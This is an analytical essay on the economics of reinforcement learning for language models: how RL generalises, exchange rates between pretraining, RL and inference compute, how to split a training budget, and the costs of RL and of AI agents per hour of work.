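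Tools can often provide richer feedback with little extra compute. A compiler error can identify the faulty line, but standard RL uses only one number for the whole answer, as *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) points out. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) shows the model the feedback and measures how the probability of each token in the answer changes. Training then reinforces the tokens that became more likely. This beat GRPO even when the researchers averaged the changes into one number per answer, so part of the benefit came from richer feedback. Part also came from assigning credit more precisely.

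A model can also learn from its own corrections. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model tries a problem, reads comments on its attempt, tries again, and then learns to give the improved answer the first time. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) needs only a right-or-wrong mark, which the model uses to revise its answer and identify the tokens at fault. The mark carries at most one bit, so the extra detail comes from what the model already knows. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) warns that existing methods of this kind don't always improve the reward and can fail to account for the delayed effects of early decisions.

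### Does RL generalise less widely?

Ord's best guess is that RL's shortage of information limits the breadth of a model's skills rather than their depth. RL can make a model extremely good at the skills that developers train, but pretraining also improves thousands of skills that nobody had in mind. A higher benchmark score used to suggest that the model had improved at other skills too, but Ord expects this to become less true.

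*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fits this guess. RL on mathematics improved performance on unfamiliar mathematics problems but hardly helped with programming and science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found much wider benefits. After RL on mathematics alone, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its original version on nearly all the tests that didn't involve reasoning.

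Cheng and colleagues took their training problems from the second of these studies and found both patterns. After the same mathematics training, Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on many tests in other subjects. The choice of base model may therefore explain some of the disagreement.

Several studies compare RL with supervised fine-tuning, which is easier to beat than pretraining. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on mathematics lowered scores on six other benchmarks by an average of 4 to 8 points, while RL left them about the same. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that RL did less damage, but that gains outside mathematics were limited. Even the advantage over fine-tuning may depend on the setup. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found the same poor transfer from fine-tuning after short training, but not after longer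 training.

The evidence that RL preserves other skills is consistent with Ord's claim, because it doesn't show that RL improves them. But the claim remains untested, because these studies mostly trained on a single subject, and pretraining on mathematics alone might also produce narrow gains. Researchers would have to compare RL and further pretraining on equally broad material to find out whether the shortage of bits makes the gains narrow.

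### A lower curve or a flatter one?

In his essay on RL scaling, Ord says only that the poor returns he estimates fit with RL's information inefficiency. He is right not to claim more, because a low number of bits per token doesn't by itself make the slope shallow. Suppose a score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in information, and each unit of compute provides r bits. Then

score = a + b × log₁₀(r × compute) = a + b × log₁₀(r) + b × log₁₀(compute)

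Making r a million times smaller moves the curve six orders of magnitude to the right, but the slope is still b.

The slope falls only if r shrinks as compute grows. This can happen when developers move to longer tasks. If answers become 3.2 times as long with each tenfold increase in compute, total information grows as the square root of compute, and the slope is half of b. Bits per answer also fall as a model approaches a 100% pass rate on a fixed set of problems, which is consistent with the flattening at the top of RL's S-curves.

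Researchers would need to measure b to turn this into a numerical forecast, and nobody seems to have done so. Counting training bits also can't predict the slope for inference, where the model doesn't learn, so it could not have produced Ord's ratio between the reinforcement learning and inference slopes. The argument did lead Thinking Machines Lab to expect that small adapters would be enough, but it offers only a possible explanation for a slope that had already been observed. Researchers could test the argument directly by training the same model on tasks with similar pass rates but very different answer lengths, and checking whether longer answers only shift the curve or also flatten it.

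## At what rate can inference or reinforcement learning replace pretraining?

A developer who can't afford ten times more pretraining can try to get the same improvement from more inference or more RL. The exchange rate between two kinds of compute is how much one must increase to match a given increase in the other, and it is easiest to express in tenfold increases. If ten times more pretraining helps as much as 15 times more inference, one tenfold increase in pretraining matches log₁₀(15), or 1.18, tenfold increases in inference. At the same rate, a hundredfold increase in pretraining matches 2.35 tenfold increases in inference, or 225 times more inference.

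### Training against search in a board game

The figure of 15 comes from a study of Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to be the first to connect their own two sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 small networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. To choose a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and uses the network to judge them. A larger search uses more test-time compute, so Jones could test a snapshot from any point in training with different amounts of it, using searches of 1 to 512 positions.

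On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the test-time compute needed for the same playing strength to about a fifteenth, until the search was down to a single position. This surprised Jones, who had expected a gain in strength to take much less compute at test time than in training. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every possible position.

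The result is weaker evidence about pretraining than it looks, because AlphaZero's training is RL and uses no human games or text. Taken at face value, it means ten times more RL compute can replace 15 times more inference compute, whereas Ord's reading of the o1 charts puts the figure at only about three times. AlphaZero may gain more from RL because its search gives the network a better move to learn from in every position, which is far more information than one right-or-wrong mark per answer.

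### A range instead of a rate

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for Epoch AI, analysed several techniques that trade one kind of compute for the other. These included tree search, repeated sampling, removing unimportant parameters after training, and training a smaller model on more text. The rates they expected for models like GPT-4 depend on the task:

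| Kind of task | Saving in training compute | Extra inference compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or skills | About 10x | 10x to 100x |
| Tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts | About 100x | 100x to 1,000x |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts in parallel | 1,000x to 10,000x | 100,000x to 1,000,000x |

The bottom row relies on a long extrapolation from coding problems, and Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in it. For other tasks, they expect each technique to trade about one order of magnitude of compute, and combinations of techniques to trade two or three at most. Beyond that, adding one kind of compute hardly helps unless the other grows too.

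They also repeated and extended the Hex experiments, and found that the rate depends on the player's strength. For weak players, ten times more training was worth about 40 times more search. For strong players, 40 times more training was worth only about 13 times more search, or roughly 5 times more for ten times more training. Close to perfect play, larger networks no longer improved enough by themselves, so extra search became more valuable. Jones's figure of 15 lies between these two values and doesn't describe weak or strong players very well.

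These estimates don't include chain of thought. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson found little data on how its benefits grew with length, because people mostly either used it or didn't, rather than varying its length. This is a serious gap because most models now use extra inference compute by reasoning for longer.

A more recent paper, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), groups models by training compute and averages the scores of the ten best models in each group at different token budgets. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25. But the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which is almost exactly Jones's rate.

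The match may be a coincidence. The two groups of models probably also differ in age, training data and RL, so training compute is unlikely to explain the whole difference in tokens. Models with more training compute also tend to be larger and use more operations per token. If they used three times as many operations, the difference in inference compute would be less than fivefold.

### A small model against one 14 times larger

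A controlled comparison needs models from the same family. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a Google model, PaLM 2-S*, with a version that had about 14 times as many parameters. The larger model answered each MATH benchmark question once. The smaller one used extra inference compute either to revise its own answers repeatedly, after fine-tuning for that purpose, or to search among solutions with the help of a second model that scored each step.

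The team gave both models the same total compute, counting pretraining and all later use. If the larger model has M times as many parameters and reads the same training text, both its pretraining and each token it writes take M times as much compute. To use up the same total, the small model can multiply its inference by

M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

where R is the number of tokens the models will write over their lifetime divided by the number of pretraining tokens. The factor of 3 appears because training takes about three times as many operations per token as generation. The multiple therefore depends heavily on how much people will use the model:

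| Tokens written per pretraining token (R) | Inference multiple for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 260 |
| 0.79 | about 63 |
| 22 | about 16 |

Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty, based on how often the small model solved them. On the easier questions, the small model with extra inference generally beat the larger one, which had 14 times more pretraining, even when heavy use limited the small model to 16 times more inference. On questions of medium difficulty, the result depended on R. On the hardest questions, extra inference hardly helped, and the larger model won against every amount the team tried.

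Several choices in the experiment favour the small model. The larger model got no extra inference and no extra training text, although Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that training text should grow along with parameters. The team also used the correct answers to sort questions by difficulty in this comparison, and didn't count the compute for the 2,048 attempts per question that this required. The small model's failure on hard questions is therefore stronger evidence than its success on easy ones.

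Those results date from before o1, and a model trained with RL to reason at length might do better on the hard questions. But if a model has almost no chance of solving a problem, extra inference should still mostly produce more failures, whereas more pretraining can raise that chance.

### Pretraining a model for repeated attempts

A developer who plans to use a lot of inference can also pretrain differently from the start. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended the Chinchilla formula to cover k attempts per question:

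L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, but L is now the average of −ln(pass@k) over a set of test questions. It falls as the model becomes more likely to succeed at least once in k attempts. For a fixed inference budget, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. The team fitted the formula to 106 small models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then looked for the best model size with both the pretraining and inference budgets fixed.

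The best models were much smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends and were trained on far more text. With 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of pretraining, a model of 37 million parameters can be trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter instead of the usual 20. Its inference budget allowed about 27 attempts per question, compared with two for a model of 455 million parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the smaller model was right at least once on 49.9% of questions and the larger one on 27.3%. The small, heavily trained models also scored higher on the other seven tests, though some scores were tiny, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on a set of school science questions.

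Using pass@k assumes that somebody can recognise a right answer, and allowing 27 guesses at a missing word is generous. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and none was trained with RL. On the three tests that had training data, the advantage persisted after fine-tuning, although the best model size moved somewhat closer to the Chinchilla rule.

The formula also implies that inference can replace only a limited amount of pretraining. As k grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so going from one attempt to infinitely many lowers L by at most G. No number of attempts can replace additional pretraining that would lower L by more than G. Roberts and colleagues find that planned inference changes the best way to divide pretraining compute between a larger model and more text, so the benefit of ten times more pretraining depends on how the developer divides it.

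### From a hundredfold to a millionfold

Pretraining compute grew about 100 times with each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and Ord asks how much more inference or RL compute would give a similar boost. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, he says it would take roughly 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold increases. By his reading of the o1 and o3 charts, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so it would take six, or a million times more RL compute. He calls the result an educated guess.

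The figure of 1,000 is at the upper end of what the papers he cites support. Villalobos and Atkinson expect 100 to 1,000 for a hundredfold saving in training, and Jones's rate gives only 225. The difference matters because the two steps multiply in the exponent. If a tenfold increase in pretraining is worth *a* tenfold increases in inference, and each of those is worth *b* tenfold increases in RL, then matching 100 times more pretraining takes

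100^(a × b)

times more RL. Ord's values are 1.5 for *a* and 2 for *b*. Small errors in reading the o1 charts would allow a *b* anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.4. The table shows how much RL would match 100 times more pretraining with different values for each step:

| Inference equal to 100x pretraining | RL needed if b is 1.4 | RL needed if b is 2 | RL needed if b is 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100x (bottom of Epoch AI's range) | 630x | 10,000x | 63,000x |
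| 225x (Jones) | 2,000x | 51,000x | 440,000x |
| 1,000x (Ord) | 16,000x | 1,000,000x | 16,000,000x |

Replacing 1,000 with Jones's 225 lowers *a* only from 1.5 to 1.18, but it cuts the answer by a factor of 20. The table's largest entry is about 25,000 times its smallest, and the table still assumes that both rates stay constant over the whole range.

A more basic problem is that "inference" means different things in the two steps. The estimates for pretraining come mostly from tree search and repeated sampling, while the estimate for RL comes from longer chains of thought. On AIME, o1 gained much less from repeated attempts than from longer reasoning. Re-ranking 1,000 attempts added only 1.54 units of log-odds to its score. In Ord's charts, RL adds 0.69 to 0.76 units per tenfold increase, so the same gain would take about 100 to 200 times more RL. If 100 times more pretraining is worth 1,000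 times more attempts, then it is worth only that much more RL, rather than a million times more. That estimate isn't reliable either, since it comes from one model and one test, but a sound comparison must use the same kind of inference in both steps.

Ord concludes that RL is unlikely to give even one more boost as large as the step from one GPT model to the next, because developers' RL compute is approaching their pretraining compute. That conclusion would still hold if such a boost required 51,000 times more RL compute, but would be much less clear if it required only a few hundred times more.

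### More pretraining makes RL work better

All of these calculations treat pretraining and RL as substitutes, but developers nearly always use them together, and each affects what the other can do. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues measured this interaction. The team pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used RL on puzzles that each had a single correct solution. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters, and fitted a joint law:

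score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C₀)

C is the RL compute, C₀ is a fixed reference amount, and the score is pass@1. The score at C₀ is f, which depends on the pretraining loss L. The change in score per tenfold increase in RL compute is g, which depends on the number of parameters N and pretraining tokens T.

Pretraining loss predicted the score after RL very well, and the score before RL less well. Its rank correlation with the score after RL was −0.93 at the lowest RL compute and −0.99 at the highest, where −1 would mean that the order of the losses exactly reversed the order of the scores. The slope also rose with the amount of pretraining text, and its correlation with the logarithm of T was 0.84. For the same amount of text, larger models improved slightly faster. When the team left out each run in turn and fitted the law to the others, the law predicted the missing run well, as long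 as they supplied that run's actual pretraining loss.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the exchange rate. Suppose a model scores 30% after one unit of RL compute and gains 5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. A model with ten times more pretraining scores 38% after the same RL and gains 8 points per tenfold increase.

| RL compute for both models | Less pretraining | Ten times more pretraining | Extra RL the weaker model needs to catch up |
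|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 30% | 38% | 40x |
| 10 units | 35% | 46% | 160x |
| 100 units | 40% | 54% | 630x |

Nothing about either model's line changes from row to row, yet the amount of RL that would replace the missing pretraining grows sixteenfold.

### How to split a training budget

A developer can use the same law to decide how much of a fixed training budget to spend on RL. Shen and colleagues searched through model sizes and splits between pretraining and RL for budgets of up to 10²¹ FLOP. In the best predicted combinations, RL's share rose from about 20% with a model of 50 million parameters to about 28% with 680 million. The amount of pretraining text stayed close to the Chinchilla-optimal amount for the rest of the budget. In their actual runs, the best share for the 20-million-parameter model rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. A weakly pretrained model gained too little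 from RL to justify starting RL early.

These shares imply an exchange rate between pretraining and RL. At the best split, a small amount of extra compute must give the same gain in either stage, because otherwise shifting compute between them would improve the result. If RL gets 20% of the compute, pretraining gets four times as much, so 1% more pretraining uses as many FLOPs as 4% more RL and gives the same gain. If RL gets 28%, 1% more pretraining is worth about 2.6% more RL.

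Ord's chain gives a ratio of 3, since six tenfold increases in RL match two in pretraining. By the same rule, a developer who accepted it would spend a quarter of the training budget on RL, which is within the range for chess. His chain also implies the 3:1:2 split between pretraining, RL and inference that he gave in his discussion with Tremlett. The agreement with chess is probably a coincidence. Shen and colleagues caution that their fitted numbers aren't predictions for language models, because their chess vocabulary has only 81 tokens, a program can check every move exactly, and the models need no knowledge of the world. But the comparison does show that a ratio can divide a budget reasonably and still produce an absurd number when extended to a millionfold increase.

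The best split also depends on the measure of success. RL hardly raised pass@16 in most of the chess models, so extra compute often raised that score more when it went to pretraining than when it went to RL. Where pass@16 stays flat as RL compute grows, no increase in RL can replace pretraining. A developer who plans to sample many answers and check them should therefore put less of the budget into RL than one who needs the first answer to be right.

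To see whether the pattern holds for ordinary text, the team pretrained a one-billion-parameter language model, mostly on mathematical text, and saved 14 versions at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each version and trained it by RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Versions with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and the RL slope again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. Because the team used only one model size, they couldn't test the effect of size or find the best share of compute for RL.

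Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL experiments provide some evidence that larger models need less RL. A model with 17 billion active parameters outperformed their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Its fitted ceiling was also higher, so it could reach scores that the smaller model could not reach with any amount of RL on the same recipe. The comparison doesn't count the larger model's extra pretraining, and the two models differed in design as well as size. In Shen and colleagues' chess models, the amount of text mattered more than the number of parameters, much as suitable text had in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

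### When would one exchange rate be enough?

Diminishing returns don't by themselves rule out a fixed rate. Let x be the logarithm of pretraining compute and y the logarithm of RL compute. A fixed rate exists if

score = F(a × x + b × y)

where F can be any rising curve, including one that flattens at the top. Ten times more pretraining is then always worth a/b tenfold increases in RL, whatever the starting point. The invented example above breaks this rule because it contains a term in which the two kinds of compute multiply each other:

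score = 30 + 8x + 5y + 3xy

Here ten times more pretraining adds 8 + 3y points, and ten times more RL adds 5 + 3x points. The ratio of these gains changes whenever either kind of compute grows.

However, a slope that rises with pretraining is not quite proof of such a term. If F is an S-curve, a weak model may be on the flat lower part and a stronger one on the steep middle. RL would then seem to work better on the stronger model even though the exchange rate was the same for both. Near the top of the curve, RL would seem to work worse on the stronger model.

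Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b may show this effect. OpenAI released both models on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times more training compute. On SciCode, a difficult test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points per extra token of reasoning. On tau2-bench, an easier test of using tools in conversation, the smaller model gained more, possibly because the larger model had less room to improve.

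The best split between pretraining and RL is a better test of whether the rate is fixed, because it doesn't depend on the shape of F. With a fixed rate, RL's best share would be b / (a + b) at every budget. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, that share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, so no fixed rate can describe it. When model size grew with the budget, the fitted share changed much less, from 20% to 28%.

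A single rate may therefore be a good enough approximation for a developer who increases model size, text and RL together and wants to know what a slightly different mix would do. It is least reliable when one kind of compute grows enormously while the others stay fixed, as in Ord's millionfold increase in RL.

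## What does each tenfold increase cost?

Ten times more RL is cheap for a developer who has done little of it so far. If pretraining costs P and RL costs a fraction r of that, the training bill is P × (1 + r). Ten times more RL raises it to P × (1 + 10r), so the bill grows by a factor of

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

Suppose pretraining costs P and RL costs a fraction r of that. Scaling up RL tenfold multiplies their combined cost by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r), which is 1.09 when r is 1%, 1.8 when r is 10%, and 5.5 when RL costs as much as pretraining. The extra spending is 9rP, whereas scaling up pretraining tenfold adds 9P. If r is 1%, the RL increase therefore needs to give only a hundredth of the gain from the pretraining increase to be equally good value.

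At a typical cloud price of $2 per processor-hour, the RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero cost about $200,000. Ten times as much RL would have cost an extra $1.8 million, compared with an extra $48 million for ten times as much pretraining. RL can also continue from a base model the developer already has, whereas ten times as much pretraining usually means building a new base model and then repeating the RL.

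### RL budgets of named models

Most developers don't publish r, and the published figures use different units. In its May 2025 essay on reasoning models, Epoch AI collected the figures it could find. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used 140,000 processor-hours of RL, less than 1% of the compute for pretraining its base model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%. Both models were first trained on reasoning generated by other companies' models, so these figures probably understate how much RL a developer needs without such data.

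Epoch AI also estimated that DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL and used 20% as much compute as V3's pretraining. That looks much too high for R1-Zero, which would have generated only about 0.2 trillion tokens even if all its answers had reached the length limit. R1 had further training, but it would have needed far more RL training than R1-Zero to match the estimate.

The most detailed disclosure from 2026 is *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, by Morrison, Smith and Strubell. It reports the measured processor-hours and energy for each stage of training Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Training the 32-billion-parameter base model took 1.12 million processor-hours, and turning it into the reasoning version took another 96,561. Nearly all of those additional hours went to RL, although the figure includes a short stage of training on preferred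 answers.

At the other extreme, xAI showed a chart at the Grok 4 launch in July 2025 in which RL compute was about equal to pretraining compute. The table also includes Ord's illustrative figures for o1 and o3.

| Model | RL relative to pretraining | Measured in | Growth in training bill from ten times more RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% | FLOPs | under 1.001x |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% | FLOPs | under 1.09x |
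| o1 (illustrative) | 1% | compute | 1.09x |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.8% | processor-hours | 1.3x |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 8.6% | processor-hours | 1.7x |
| o3 (illustrative) | 10% | compute | 1.8x |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | compute, from xAI's chart | 5.5x |

Ord estimates that developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold by October 2025 while no more than doubling their total training costs. He thinks RL would need another millionfold increase for one more improvement on the scale of a new GPT generation, and says this would cost a million times as much as current training. If RL and pretraining start with equal compute, the formula gives half of that, which is just as unaffordable. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 processors, so Ord's figure would mean replacing each one with five data centres of 200,000 processors.

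The other exchange rates between RL and pretraining imply lower training costs. Scaling RL compute 51,000-fold would raise the cost of training about 25,000-fold. The estimate based on repeated attempts calls for 100 to 200 times more RL compute, which would raise the cost 50- to 100-fold. A company whose budget quadruples every year could afford that in about three years.

### Did RL growth slow down?

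In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI forecast that RL compute couldn't keep growing much faster than the rest of training compute. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which it released four months apart. If that pace continued, Epoch AI expected RL compute to catch up with total training compute, perhaps within a year, and then grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold per year. A tenfold increase would then take 20 months instead of four.

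The date of the slowdown depends on how much compute RL used at the start. If pretraining compute stays constant and RL compute grows tenfold every four months, RL matches pretraining in eight months if it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, or in a year if it starts at 0.1%. Epoch AI was unsure of the starting point, but growth was so fast that the range of plausible dates was narrow.

Grok 4 fits the forecast, since xAI reported near-parity only two months later. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached that level but were probably close. Olmo 3's 8.6% shows that not every developer has moved so far towards RL. The largest companies haven't published a comparable split for their 2026 models, so we can't yet confirm the forecast's timing for them.

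The slowdown follows almost entirely from arithmetic. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a company that moved its whole training budget to RL would only double its RL compute. After that, RL compute can't grow faster than the budget. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold per year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Those totals include training, research and serving customers, so they don't measure RL growth, but they show roughly how fast RL could keep growing without taking compute from other work. Anthropic was already spending nearly $10 billion a quarter, which makes many more years of fourfold growth hard to imagine.

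Epoch AI named two other possible obstacles. Developers might run out of suitable problems, or they might need so many experiments to choose problems and reward methods that the final run becomes a small part of the cost.

### What the operation counts leave out

Morrison and colleagues' data show that FLOPs can greatly understate the cost of RL. The training side of the Olmo RL run processed 18.7 billion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP at 8 operations per parameter per token. Building the base model took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the processors averaged 30% of their peak speed. RL therefore used 0.4% as many FLOPs as the base model, but 6.5% as much energy and 8.6% as many processor-hours. The FLOP figure for RL is somewhat too low if the model wrote answers that the training side never used, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

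Most of the difference comes from slow generation. The processors that updated the model spent about 75% of their time waiting for new answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens. They waited this long even though generation and training ran at the same time and the software filled gaps left by short answers. Morrison and colleagues estimate that 54% of the generation capacity would have been wasted if those gaps had not been filled. A developer who rents processors pays for the idle ones too, so r in processor-hours reflects the cost better.

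RL's share of compute is even larger when development is included. Experiments, failed runs and tests of different recipes took 82% of all the processor-hours for Olmo 3, including 68.5% of the hours for pretraining and 91–93% of those for RL. If the same proportions held for the 32-billion-parameter model alone, including development would raise RL from about 9% of pretraining to between 30% and 40%. However, many experiments are small and wouldn't need repeating at ten times the size, so the next tenfold increase might take less compute than these proportions imply.

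Developers also need problems to train on, and *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) finds that data can cost more than compute. It estimates that even cheap machine-written annotation costs $0.001 per example, while the compute to train a small model on that example costs $0.00002 to $0.0003. With long reasoning, compute costs more than such data. At $2 per processor-hour, Olmo's figures imply a cost of about 10 cents for each 10,000-token answer, a hundred times that of the cheap annotation.

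Training an agent to write software adds the cost of running that software. Each attempt needs its own environment, in which the agent can change files and run tests. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that measurements of coding agents show extra costs for both starting and running these environments. This work often uses ordinary processors, so it doesn't appear in a count of the model's operations. But if the expensive AI processors have to wait for slow tests, each attempt also costs more to generate.

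Some increases in RL compute also make the run longer, whatever the budget. Suppose each round of training waits for an answer of 32,768 tokens, which the model writes at 100 tokens per second. A round then takes at least five and a half minutes, and 5,000 rounds take 19 days on any number of processors. Generating ten times as many answers per round needn't take longer, but answers ten times as long would extend the run to more than six months. Overlapping the rounds can save some of this time.

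### Paying once or paying at every use

Training is a one-off cost, whereas someone has to pay for extra inference every time the model uses it. Suppose people will ask the model Q questions, each costing c to answer. A developer can either spend T on more training or multiply the inference for each question by k to get the same improvement. The first option costs T + Qc in total, and the second costs Qkc. Training is cheaper when

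T < Q × c × (k − 1)

Suppose a model's pretraining cost $100 million and its RL cost $1 million. Ten times more RL would cost an extra $9 million. Suppose also that this improves the model as much as tripling inference, which is roughly Ord's estimate from o1. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, tripling inference would add two cents per question, so the extra RL would pay for itself after 450 million questions, or 45 days at 10 million questions a day. If RL had already cost $100 million, as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase would cost $900 million and take more than 12 years to pay off.

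The calculation assumes that ordinary answers cost the same after the extra training. If more RL makes them 1.5 times as long, the saving falls to 1.5 cents per question, and break-even rises to 600 million questions. If it makes them three times as long, the extra training saves nothing. More pretraining also raises the cost of each answer if it produces a larger model.

Since Q × c is the total inference bill, the condition also shows how large RL can become before another tenfold increase stops paying. Let s be the lifetime inference bill divided by the original training bill. With k = 3, more RL is cheaper as long as r is below 2s / (9 − 2s):

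| Inference bill relative to training bill | Ten times more RL pays if RL costs less than |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% of pretraining |
| 1 | 29% of pretraining |
| 2 | 80% of pretraining |
| 4 | 8 times pretraining |

When inference spending is more than 4.5 times the training bill, more RL is cheaper than more inference at any r. Ord says frontier developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, which would put them below the table's second row. Ten times more RL could therefore be worth buying for a heavily used model even near parity, if it still gave the same gain as three times more inference.

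That overstates the case for training in one respect. A user can ask for longer reasoning on only the questions that need it, while training costs the same however few questions benefit. The inference bill in the table should therefore include only those questions. If the total inference bill is twice the training cost and those questions account for a tenth of it, s is 0.2, and more RL is worthwhile only while r is below about 5%.

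Using ten times as many reasoning tokens doesn't always cost ten times as much. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill for coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. An agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier work at every turn, so about 90% or more of its tokens are input that the provider has already processed and charges for at a low rate. Output is about 3% of the tokens but half of the bill. If output grew tenfold and everything else stayed the same, the bill would grow 5.5-fold. In practice, the agent would probably have to reread some of the extra output, which would raise the bill further.

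When a person is waiting for the result, their time can cost more than the tokens. At 100 tokens per second, going from 10,000 tokens to 100,000 adds 15 minutes. If the person's time costs $60 an hour and they can't do anything else in the meantime, the delay costs $15. The extra tokens would cost 90 cents at $10 per million. Extra training avoids that delay, so c should include the cost of waiting time when someone is waiting.

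### What an agent costs per hour of work

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) compares the cost of extra inference with wages. It divides the agent's cost for a task by the time a person would need to do it, which gives an hourly rate for the agent.

Ord uses a METR chart showing how the length of task each model can complete half the time grows with spending. At first, the length grows faster than the cost, so the hourly rate falls. Past the point Ord calls the sweet spot, each further gain in length costs proportionally more, until the curve levels off. In the chart, a human engineer costs about $120 an hour.

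| Model | Point on its curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Tasks of 1.5 hours, its limit | $350 |

At these rates, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one. The longer task takes 2.7 times as long and costs about 25 times as much, so the cost rises nearly tenfold with each doubling in length. This is close to the eightfold increase per doubling that Greenblatt suggested for a model past its efficient range. At its limit, o3 costs about $525 per attempt and fails half the time, so each success costs over $1,000 even if checking the work is free, compared with $180 for a person.

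Models that could handle longer tasks also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord treats this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but the correlation is weak and there are few models. The prices of OpenAI's models also seem to have been estimates based on o1, and he suspects that the true costs were several times lower. If so, o3's hourly cost at its limit would be below the human wage. GPT-5's curve would be just as steep, because lowering every price by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between the costs of two tasks.

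### How quickly does the same capability get cheaper?

Epoch AI objected in February 2026 that Ord's comparison included only models that were among the best when they came out. The first model to do a task may be expensive, but later models can do it for less because they can be smaller, reason in fewer tokens and run on better hardware. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost falls five- to tenfold per year, so a task that cost $50,000 at first could cost $500 two years later.

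Epoch AI's main example is the fall from 43 million output tokens to 5 million for about the same score on FrontierMath. The newer model had a higher price per token, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold per year. Epoch AI adds that the trend may slow because very small models might not be able to act as general agents. It also notes that models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than in less familiar work.

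Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a similar rate by combining benchmark scores and token counts with archived prices. They looked at models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold per year. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at open-weight models, where competition leaves little room for a markup, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. The remaining fall in cost was about threefold per year.

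But they also found that the cost of running the best models rose between threefold and 18-fold per year, because larger models and longer reasoning more than offset the lower price per token. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending on inference. Ord and Epoch AI are therefore both right, because buyers who want last year's performance pay much less this year, while those who always want the best available performance keep paying more.

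A later Epoch AI report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, with Luke Emberson, 2026), found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell even faster. It tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. After 2023, the price fell 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold per year. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, it fell 66% per quarter (about 75-fold per year) when a level of performance was new, but only 32% per quarter (about fivefold per year) after two years.

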